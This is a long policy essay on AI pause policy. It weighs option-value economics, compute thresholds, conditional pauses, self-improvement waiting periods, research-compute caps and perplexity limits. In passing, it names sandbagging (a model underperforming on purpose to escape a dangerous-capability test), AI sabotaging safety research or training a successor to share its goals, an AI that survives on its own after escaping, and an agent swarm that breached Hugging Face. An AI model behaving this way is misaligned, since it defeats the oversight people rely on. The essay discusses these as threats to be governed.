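The number of chips would still matter, because with equally good models and a seventh of the compute, China could run about a seventh as many copies, or the same number with a seventh as much time to think. Better algorithms would let both countries do more with their chips but would not change that ratio. The gap could affect how many factories and offices use AI, and how many software flaws a government's agents can find in a week. Hanso (2025) quotes Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, as saying that such an advantage compounds over time into a broader economic one.

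The advantage lasts only while there is more useful work than the available chips can do. A government that wants 100 expert AI hackers gains little from being able to run a million, and a seventh of a very large number may be enough for most purposes. China would also have time to expand its own chip production while the amount of computing it needed stayed the same. Epoch AI already expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, although it expects Nvidia to get more computing out of each gigabyte.

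Under a low ceiling, the controls are therefore a tool of ordinary economic and military rivalry. They might still be worthwhile for the United States, but hospitals and businesses in China, and customers in the five countries that the November rule added, would have to wait longer for AI that poses no threat to anyone.

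## When is it worth paying to keep the option of a later pause?

A government that can't tell whether the ceiling is high or low doesn't have to decide today whether to pause. It can let development continue while paying for what a later pause would need, such as a record of where the chips are and a way to check what they are being used for. This gives it an option in the investor's sense, which is the right to act later without any duty to do so. Anthropic, a leading developer, said on June 4, 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

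An option is worth keeping only if its holder will learn something useful before deciding whether to use it, and if it will still work by then. Economists developed this theory in the 1970s while studying forests and wild rivers.

### Why waiting can be worth money

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and, separately, the French economist Claude Henry studied irreversible decisions. To illustrate with invented values, suppose a forest's owner can clear it now or later. Clearing it is worth 100. If it stays standing, it will turn out to be worth either 180, perhaps because a plant in it yields a drug, or nothing, with equal probability. Never clearing the forest is therefore worth 90 on average, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors clearing it.

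But an owner who waits for the answer can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, which is worth 140 on average. That is 40 more than clearing at once, so the owner should wait as long as the delay costs less than 40. If X is the value of preserving and Y the value of clearing, the gain from waiting is

E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. This gain can't be negative, because an owner who learns nothing useful can still do what seemed best at the start.

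*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the formula also describes a company that can postpone building a factory. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting, and that this value doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Few studies estimate how large option values are in practice, and their results differ. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. But in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over three-quarters of what people would pay for cleaner water.

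### Damage is permanent, and so is the bill

In the forest example, only clearing is irreversible. Environmental policy often involves two irreversibilities, and Pindyck (2006) points out in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that they work in opposite directions. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a power company required to install equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the money, which is a reason to wait until the equipment is clearly necessary.

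In a numerical example from Pindyck (2001), *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, waiting is slightly better than acting at once. Ending a certain kind of pollution costs $2 billion and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so acting at once passes the usual cost-benefit test. In ten years, however, people will learn whether each ton does half as much harm as they expected or one and a half times as much. If they wait and then act only in the worse case, they save an average of $1.33 billion in policy costs and suffer an average of $1.24 billion in extra damage.

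Whether to wait depends on how permanent the damage is. In that calculation, 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% disappears, the extra damage from waiting rises to $1.49 billion, and acting immediately is better.

Pindyck then makes the future more uncertain: the harm per ton will be either zero or twice what people expected, with the same average as before. This makes waiting much more attractive, even though the bad outcome is now worse. In the bad case, people adopt the policy whether they waited or not. They gain from waiting only in the good case, where they avoid paying for a policy they didn't need. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

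Both irreversibilities apply to AI. Once developers know how to build a dangerous system, nobody can make them forget, and nobody can recall weights that a company has published. Nobody can recover the years lost to a pause either, and a pause might never end, as Bostrom fears. But unlike the purchase of smoke-cleaning equipment, a pause can end early, which avoids the remaining losses. Pindyck allows for this by assuming that society can recover part of a policy's cost if it reverses the policy. The more it can recover, the less it risks by acting early.

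### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the ceiling is high, in which case unrestrained development causes a loss of 100 and a successful pause causes a loss of 20, which includes delayed benefits and remaining danger. If the ceiling is low, unrestrained development causes no loss and a pause causes a loss of 15. Keeping the ability to pause adds a loss of 1. The government learns whether the ceiling is high or low before it has to choose, but a pause that starts so late works only 70% of the time. If it fails, the loss is 100, the same as without a pause.

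| Policy | Loss if the ceiling is high | Loss if the ceiling is low | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Pause now | 20 | 15 | 16.5 |
| Keep the option | 45 | 1 | 14.2 |

The 45 is the cost of the option plus the average result of a late pause: 1 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100.

The terms of the break-even formula show where the advantage comes from. As before, p is the probability of a high ceiling, G is the good a pause does if the ceiling is high (here 100 − 20 = 80), and H is the harm it does if the ceiling is low (15). Let q be the chance that a late pause works and k the cost of keeping the option. The option is better than pausing now when

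(1 − p)H > k + p(1 − q)G.

The left side is the government's average gain from avoiding a needless pause, which is 10.5. The right side is the sum of what the government gives up to keep the option (1) and the average loss from the risk that the late pause fails (7.2). The left side is larger by 2.3, so keeping the option is better.

That margin is thin. Pausing now is better if a late pause works less than about 60% of the time, or if the chance of a high ceiling is above about 36%. Keeping the option beats doing nothing as long as pqG is greater than k, which here requires only a 2% chance of a high ceiling. If a government could only pause now or do nothing, it would pause if it put that chance above 16%. The option therefore changes the best policy from doing nothing to keeping the option for people who put the chance between 2% and 16%, and from pausing now to keeping the option for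 those who put it between 16% and 36%.

The size of the catastrophe matters even more. If someone counts future generations and so puts the loss at 1,000 instead of 100, a late pause would have to work about 97% of the time to be a better choice than pausing now. This may explain why people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether to wait. Someone who mainly fears extinction can hardly accept a pause that fails three times in ten, however much money it saves in the other cases.

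The result would also change if the government could easily reverse a pause. If it could pause now, learn a third of the way through that the ceiling is low, and end the pause then, the loss under a low ceiling would be 5 instead of 15. The average loss from pausing now would fall to 9.5, well below the average loss from keeping the option. But a pause stops the large training runs that would show where capabilities level off, so the government might never learn that the ceiling is low.

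### How the option could disappear

The 70% in the example is the most important number and the hardest to estimate. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) examines what could lower it. He lists 15 developments that could make a regime like the MIRI draft difficult or impossible, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each development would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
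|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | Algorithms improve; new methods or more inference make small training runs dangerous | Training spreads across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone builds one; someone releases one; a model that can survive without people gets loose | | |
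| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Only five of the 15 are in the "almost impossible" column, so the option is less fragile than the paper's title suggests. But those five include better algorithms, which arrive every year, and the creation of a dangerous model, which a pause is meant to prevent.

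Barnett explains why one such model could be enough. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. Normal training also leaves many copies on different machines. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived, so governments would have to watch even small clusters.

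Barnett defines a dangerous model very broadly, as any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop one that could, or be modified to do either. He treats existing systems as outside the definition, so people could keep using them during a pause. But companies already use AI in their research, and nobody has a test for how much help is "substantial". Under a strict reading, part of the window may already have closed.

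### What the preparations would cost

Barnett recommends steps that he thinks would impose fairly small costs now. Governments would locate existing chips and crack down on smuggling. New chips would have to prove their location in order to work, using a mechanism that owners could not disable or tamper with. Small customers would mostly rent computing power through the cloud instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centers. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would keep the supply chain concentrated.

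He also wants governments to fund monitoring that can distinguish training from inference and withstand an attack by a state. Existing designs for such monitoring are prototypes and demonstrations. Developers would have to report their models' abilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and inspectors might work permanently at their sites, as they do at American nuclear plants. The United States and China could begin by exchanging the locations of their main data centers. Barnett cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other.

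A register of large data centers is cheap, but limits on chip sales and equipment exports take business away from particular companies, and chips that stop working when they can't confirm their location add a new way for a hospital's computers to fail. Barnett doesn't estimate the total cost of these measures. In the worked example, the option is worth keeping only if it costs no more than 3.3, and each ten percentage points that preparation adds to the chance of a successful late pause are worth 2.4.

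Barnett works at MIRI, whose *Summary* (2026) concludes that the only acceptable course is for humanity to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. Someone with that view would see paying for the switch as the first stage of a pause, not as insurance that people will probably never need. This doesn't make his analysis wrong, but it gives him little reason to dwell on what the preparations would cost if the ceiling is low.

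Opponents of a pause have reached a similar recommendation. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues against both a treaty restricting frontier AI and a moratorium on data centers. It recommends avoiding heavy rules for now while building the government's ability to regulate, through expert staff, flexible legal powers and better information. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will start too late.

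Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money to keep the option of a later pause, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted, as long as AI companies could carry on much as before. They accept that most of the work would be redundant if progress leveled off. Their proposal is fairly safe under a low ceiling, because it would waste some public money without depriving anyone of better AI. It is weaker under a high ceiling, because even a capable agency can't stop a training run in a data center it doesn't know about. Barnett's chip tracking would reveal such data centers, but it would also burden the industry, and Winter and Bullock would probably want to examine that burden closely.

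### Would there be a warning?

Barnett argues that governments will have no reliable indicator that they are about to pass a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to tell when a model could start a runaway process of AI research. He therefore urges governments to act early.

The claim is most convincing for dangerous models. Abilities can appear abruptly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did, and tests with small token budgets can miss them. A government could easily learn about a dangerous ability only after the model exists.

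Algorithms are visibly becoming more efficient, but nobody knows precisely how fast. Barnett quotes estimates ranging from 3× to 60× a year. If a dangerous model now takes 100 times as much compute as a cap allows, officials could see that it would eventually fit under the cap without knowing whether that would take one year or four.

Governments get better warning from hardware, because customs records and satellite images show roughly where chips go. Even if a government doesn't know how many hidden chips would be too many, it can see the number rising and set a cautious limit.

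So there are warnings, but no clear line marks the last moment to act. Barnett seems to accept this in practice, since he also wants governments to track AI capabilities to know when to impose restraints, which would be pointless if the measurements were uninformative.

His claim also counts against his own recommendation. If there were no useful warning, a later pause would usually come too late. In the worked example, q would fall below 60% and the best policy would be to pause now. Keeping the option makes sense only for people who expect warnings to be imperfect but better than nothing.

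Keeping the option also makes sense only for a limited time. If q starts at 70% and falls by five percentage points a year as chips spread and algorithms improve, it drops below the break-even point after two years. A government that keeps the option would have to repeat the calculation regularly, and might have to pause before it had the information it was waiting for.

How much precaution this calls for with AI is unclear. Pindyck discusses the same difficulty with climate tipping points, where damage becomes catastrophic at some unknown level of warming. Not knowing that threshold favors earlier and stronger action, but it doesn't settle how much to do. Pindyck asks, for example, whether countries should therefore cut emissions to 1930 levels.

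### A free range up to a hard limit

Another problem for a government that lets development continue is that developers learn about the dangers first and may not report them honestly. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) examines which rule works best when the regulator doesn't know what developers will find out, how fast, or whether they can find out anything.

In their model, a developer chooses how far to develop a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. This could be measured by the number of operations in the largest training run. Nobody can reverse development, and the developer learns more about the technology only by continuing. Whatever the evidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, for instance because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator can charge the developer an amount that depends on where development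 stops, and looks for the charge that gives the best result in the worst case.

Under the best rule, which is simple, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, then develops freely at no further charge until it reaches a hard limit, where it must stop.

To see why, suppose a developer thinks a technology is 60% likely to be beneficial. (These numbers are invented too.) Each unit of development earns the developer 1 if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. The average gain is 0.2 a unit, so without new information the developer never wants to stop. If the technology is harmful, l units of development also do 0.1 × l² of damage to other people. The average payoff for the regulator, who counts that damage, is

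0.2l − 0.04l².

The regulator's average payoff is highest at 2.5 units, falls to zero at 5, and reaches −380 at 100. Koh and Sanguanmoo set the limit at 5 units, where the sum of the two parties' average payoffs is highest. The fee is 1, which is all the developer expects to gain at that limit. If the regulator cares much more about the harm than about the fee, the limit moves down toward 2.5.

Below the limit, the developer's own judgment is useful. If the developer is keener to continue than the regulator, any bad news that makes the developer want to stop would make the regulator want to stop too. A charge on each further step could make the developer's decision a less reliable guide, because the developer might stop to avoid the charge when the regulator would have preferred to continue.

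The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each time nothing goes wrong, the developer gains just enough confidence to justify another step, while a regulator with the same evidence would stop. This pattern is natural when the harm would come as one rare disaster, because every quiet year looks like evidence of safety. The regulator can't distinguish such a developer from one with excellent reasons for confidence. In some versions of the model, the regulator's worst-case loss grows without bound if there is no limit, and a tax that rises steadily with development may not prevent this. A steep enough tax can work as well as a hard limit. With either one, though, the regulator sometimes stops a developer whom both sides would have wanted to continue.

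If the regulator is also learning, it should raise or lower the limit only as its own beliefs change, however confident the developer sounds. A regulator with its own experts can therefore allow more development than one without them, which supports Winter and Bullock's case for hiring expert staff.

Applied to AI, the rule resembles an option to pause later, with a limit as a backstop. Development continues below the limit and may reveal where capabilities level off, which a pause today would not. If they level off below the limit, the limit blocks nothing. Calero's proposal also has a hard cap, but he would tax research compute below it to slow progress towards it. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, slower progress has no value in itself.

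The model leaves out much of what makes AI hard to regulate. It has one developer and one regulator, so no rival can exceed the limit. The rule also needs a starting estimate of how likely the technology is to be beneficial, and experts disagree enormously about that. The limit in the theorem applies to the state of the technology. A fixed limit on training operations would be much softer, because the technology could still advance every year as algorithms improve.

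### False alarms and ignored alarms

A tool for stopping AI development might also stop harmless development. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that regulatory agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology and public opinion don't change. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. So to keep the same control over powerful AI, an agency would have to cover more companies and more kinds of chip every year. Since there is no natural boundary between AI and other software, he sees a real risk that the agency would end up regulating most computing.

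The American government has already used such powers with little explanation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, and CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the security concerns the department cited as "undefined". An agency that could switch off whole data centers might act just as quickly.

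Suppose that under a low ceiling there is a chance f that the government pauses anyway. With the other numbers from the example, the average loss from keeping the option is

31 − 24q + 10.5f.

When q is 70%, the option is better than pausing now only if f is below about 22%. It is better than doing nothing even if a false alarm is certain, because its average loss is then 24.7, compared with 30 for doing nothing.

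The opposite failure is that a warning comes and nobody responds. According to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), automated monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had the monitors but was not running them during the tests. A government might likewise buy much more expensive equipment and not use it. It might also see the danger but hesitate because voters, companies and the armed forces had come to depend on AI.

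A late pause works only if the warning arrives in time, the government acts on it, and the technical means to stop development still exist. If each of these is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance of all three is only 51%. That is below the break-even point of 60%, so pausing now is the better policy. Each would have to be about 85% likely to reach break-even.

A government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer real dangers but order more needless pauses. In the example, a percentage point of q is worth about 2.3 percentage points of f, so a government that paused fairly readily would do better than one that waited for proof. But if a needless pause tended to become permanent, as Hanson worries, H would be far larger than 15 and false alarms would matter much more.

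### What if waiting teaches nothing?

Waiting to pause is supposed to give people time to learn where the ceiling on AI capability lies, and a pause is supposed to give them time to learn how to make AI safe, but they may fail to learn either.

Hanson doubts that a pause would help much with safety. He argues that people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, so they can't learn much about powerful AI while preventing it from existing. One of his readers answered that a pause could help even without brilliant new ideas, because companies in a hurry make careless mistakes that existing knowledge could prevent. The reader attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to such mistakes.

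If Hanson is right, G is smaller, but the option can still be worth keeping. Suppose a pause under a high ceiling reduces the loss from 100 to only 80. Pausing now would then lead to an average loss of 34.5, which is worse than doing nothing. Keeping the option would be better than either, with an average loss of 26.8, because the government would pause only if the ceiling was high.

Failing to learn about the ceiling weakens the case for waiting more. The worked example assumes that the government finds out in time whether the ceiling is high, but it may not, because rapid progress doesn't show that superintelligence is reachable and a plateau may be limited to one method. A government that has learned nothing by the time it must choose still faces a 30% chance of a high ceiling, but it has paid to keep the option and its pause is less reliable. The average loss is then 24.7 with a late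 pause and 31 with no pause, compared with 16.5 for a pause at the start. People who expect no useful evidence about the ceiling should therefore decide now. With the numbers used here, they should pause if they think a high ceiling is more than 16% likely, and otherwise neither pause nor pay to keep the option.

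## Which designs hold up under both assumptions?

A limit on AI can apply to things other than the size of a training run, such as what a model can do, how old it is, or how much of a company's computing goes into research. Most of the proposals from the second half of 2026 take one of these forms. It helps to compare them by how much time each would gain if the ceiling is high, how much would be lost if the ceiling is low, how fast better algorithms would weaken it, and how easily a government could lift it without a sudden jump in capability.

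### Thresholds that stay put

In a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, called fixed thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Small models were increasingly outperforming much larger ones because of better data and training, and a count of training operations doesn't measure what a model gains from extra computation at inference. No model then in use had passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so officials were guessing where danger would begin.

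Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answer this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the same year. They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argue that a threshold should only pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that the precautions a developer must take should depend on other evidence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* agrees, and adds that any law that uses a threshold needs a procedure for updating it.

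This is a good answer for harmless models that exceed the threshold, since their developers lose little. It doesn't help with dangerous models that stay below it, and by late 2026 that problem had become real. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. California's threshold is 10^26, so a law meant to single out the most capable models may miss some of them, unless later training pushes their totals above it.

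A fixed compute threshold gains no time by itself, because it doesn't stop anyone from developing AI. For the same reason, it does little harm under a low ceiling, and a government can repeal it without causing a surge of delayed progress.

### Thresholds that move

Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does, but lawmakers could move them in either direction. If they raised a threshold of 10^26 operations fivefold each year, in line with the growth of the largest training runs, it would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If they instead cut it to a third each year, to match the efficiency gains that the MIRI draft assumes, it would fall to about 1.1 × 10^25, which is 1/225 of the higher threshold.

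Raising the threshold keeps the rules focused on a few leading companies, whose models are the most likely to show new dangers, while lowering it keeps the rules covering models with a known danger. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, a model trained with a ninth as many will be able to do the same two years later.

A threshold that falls as efficiency improves becomes more burdensome because it covers ever cheaper training runs. On a chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. If efficiency improves threefold a year and computation also gets cheaper at Epoch AI's rate, a run at the falling threshold costs only about $350,000 after four years, and university departments would be filing reports.

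If capabilities level off next year, a threshold that rises by a fixed formula will soon cover nothing, because nobody will have a reason to train larger models. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying the threshold to the compute used to train the best models. McCandlish's disclosure suggests they should do so even if progress continues. The falling threshold still works under a low ceiling, because dangerous abilities keep getting cheaper to reproduce. If capabilities don't level off, regulators need both thresholds, perhaps with heavier duties for models above the higher one.

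### Pauses that wait for a trigger

A conditional pause begins only when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a version that covers several companies. Each developer tests its models. If a model fails, its developer stops certain research, and the other developers stop related work once they hear of it. They study the ability, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety standards.

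A pause that starts only when a model reaches a set trigger does almost no harm under a low ceiling if the trigger lies above that ceiling, because no model ever reaches it. In the earlier worked example, a successful pause prevented a loss of 80 under a high ceiling and a needless one caused a loss of 15, so an immediate pause beat doing nothing if a high ceiling was more than 16% likely. Now suppose the pause instead depends on a test that catches the danger in time in 70% of cases and gives a false alarm in 10%. The average benefit under a high ceiling is then 56 and the average harm under a low one is 1.5, so the break-even probability of a high ceiling falls below 3%, before counting the cost of testing.

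But all of this depends on the 70%. A test can miss an ability because the token budget is too small or because the model underperforms on purpose. And a thief could copy a model's weights before anyone tests it. The trigger also has to be an ability that AI does not have yet. If the trigger is the ability to break into a well-defended company, the models of 2026 already have it, and the pause would begin at once however high the ceiling is.

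Companies have made promises of this kind since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. By the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Anthropic, more than 16 companies had committed to follow safety plans. The promises have since weakened. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping would help nobody if competitors pressed ahead. Its revised policy called for delay mainly when the company was leading the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

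The best-known halt of 2026 followed an accident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach of Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company may stop when it is frightened enough, but that is very different from stopping because it has reached a threshold in a policy document.

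AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes replacing the single test with a limit on total risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company is to cause an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance of a takeover would pass 40% after about 17 months. AI Futures Project admits that this figure is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But in the paper's example, a full-speed race carries a 75% risk, and the United States could reduce that to roughly 40% while staying ahead of China.

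If capabilities level off next year, honest assessors would report a low risk of takeover, and a limit on that risk would not hold any company back. If capabilities keep rising, companies could advance whenever they had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose slower but safer methods. However, the assessments would depend on judgment. Companies would press for favorable ones, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute limit that applies to everyone.

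### Slowing the AI that builds AI

Most of the 2026 proposals are about recursive self-improvement. In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about it, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their reason was that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026).

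The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signers wanted preparation, not an immediate change of pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also finds no call for a pause. The letter therefore amounts to a proposal to spend money on keeping the option of slowing down later. If capabilities level off next year, governments will have spent some money on tools they don't need. Otherwise, the tools will gain time only if somebody uses them.

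In September Amodei offered a plan with three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors have at some banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

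He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. One of his reasons for pacing doesn't depend on superintelligence. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators who could spot such a swarm would be worth having even if AI stopped improving soon afterward.

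Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators immediately, but the other two steps need rivals and governments to join. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive suggested that everyone slow down. A leading company does have an interest in preserving its lead. That is a good reason to want outside evaluators and laws, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the plan, because the plan asks for both.

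*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it.

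The speed limit is the most concrete part. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it in research on better models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh reports. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how short a 14-day wait is. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. The periods that Amodei proposes for the law would add up to between one year and a year and a half. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because people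 and older models can keep working during each wait.

AI Futures Project has a much stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help with AI research. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage safety research or train its successor to share its goals.

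Waiting periods are useful to anyone unsure about the ceiling because they slow progress most when it is fastest. If a new generation takes six months to build and then has to wait 90 days before it can work on the next, the cycle lengthens from six months to nine. If AI researchers cut the building time to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle from one month to four. AI Futures Project makes the same point about its nine-month rule, and suggests that people who doubt rapid self-improvement could accept the rule because they expect it to change little.

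If capabilities level off next year, the nine-month rule will eventually restrict almost nothing, without anyone having to repeal it, because nine months after the last real advance the permitted models will be as good as the newest ones. Better algorithms don't get around the rule either, because it doesn't depend on how many operations a model took to train. Its weak points are that auditors must decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and that companies in other countries can ignore an American law. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, so it thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, whichever domestic rule it chose.

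### Rationing research compute

A government can also limit the computing used for research. Calero's plan, described earlier, combines a hard cap on each company's research compute with a tax on use just below the cap and a separate cap on training runs. A company could exceed its normal allowance if it had an approved case that it could manage faster progress safely, which would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety.

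The tax weakens over time, since companies will pay more for research compute as it becomes more productive. Calero sees some merit in this, because it releases part of the overhang that would build up behind a fixed cap. He also admits that company-level caps hold back only the leaders, so smaller rivals would close in on them. If published research and ideas shared between companies kept progress going, the government would need a cap for the whole field.

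If capabilities level off next year, companies will probably cut their research spending anyway, and many will drop below the tax threshold. The remaining drawback is slower work on making models cheaper. If progress continues, the time gained depends on where the government sets the cap, and Calero does not commit to a number. He would raise or lower it as evidence came in, possibly with automatic triggers because officials may react too slowly.

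AI Futures Project would set minimum shares of compute for uses other than making models more capable. Companies might have to spend 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the 25%. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then be paying for research its competitors could also use. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a small safety minimum, around 5%, to find out how much secrecy useful safety work needs.

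In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) developed the idea further. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. The company would then shift compute away from capabilities research.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, beginning in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway self-improvement) by about a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. The cap cuts research compute to less than a quarter of its original level. If the company's total compute grows fivefold a year, as the largest training runs have, research compute returns to that level in about 11 months.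 Better algorithms shorten the delay, though they should also arrive more slowly with less compute for experiments.

Larsen and Dean say that a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as *AI 2040* or MIRI's international agreement. If they are right, the cap is valuable mainly as a way to reach a treaty, and a government that didn't use the year to pursue one would gain little.

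Under a low ceiling, the cap does little harm, and customers may even benefit at first. When the example company's capabilities research falls to about 20%, the share of its compute that serves customers rises to 51%, so prices or waiting times should fall. However, the company would be slower to find cheaper ways to train and run its models, because Larsen and Dean's cap covers any work that helps capabilities even slightly.

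A government could raise the cap by a few percentage points at a time. Abolishing it all at once would be dangerous under a high ceiling, because the chips would already be in place and the company could put more than four times as much compute into research the next day.

So far companies have adopted only part of the transparency half of the idea, and none has accepted the 15% cap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

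### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would limit how well a model predicts text, as measured by perplexity, which is how unsure the model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the prediction error, or loss, in scaling laws. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that this number tracks the main source of progress in AI and should inform shared safety standards. He published the company's own figures as a first step.

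overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At around 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The statement assumes a high ceiling, but the design doesn't depend on one, because the first limit has no effect if capabilities level off before reaching it.

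If they don't, companies could reach the first limit very soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. These rates are a weak basis for a forecast because they come from so few models, all from one company, but they show that developers might reach a limit of this kind with little warning.

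A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute cap. Better pretraining methods let developers train more capable models without exceeding the cap, but they also lower perplexity, so developers reach the perplexity limit sooner.

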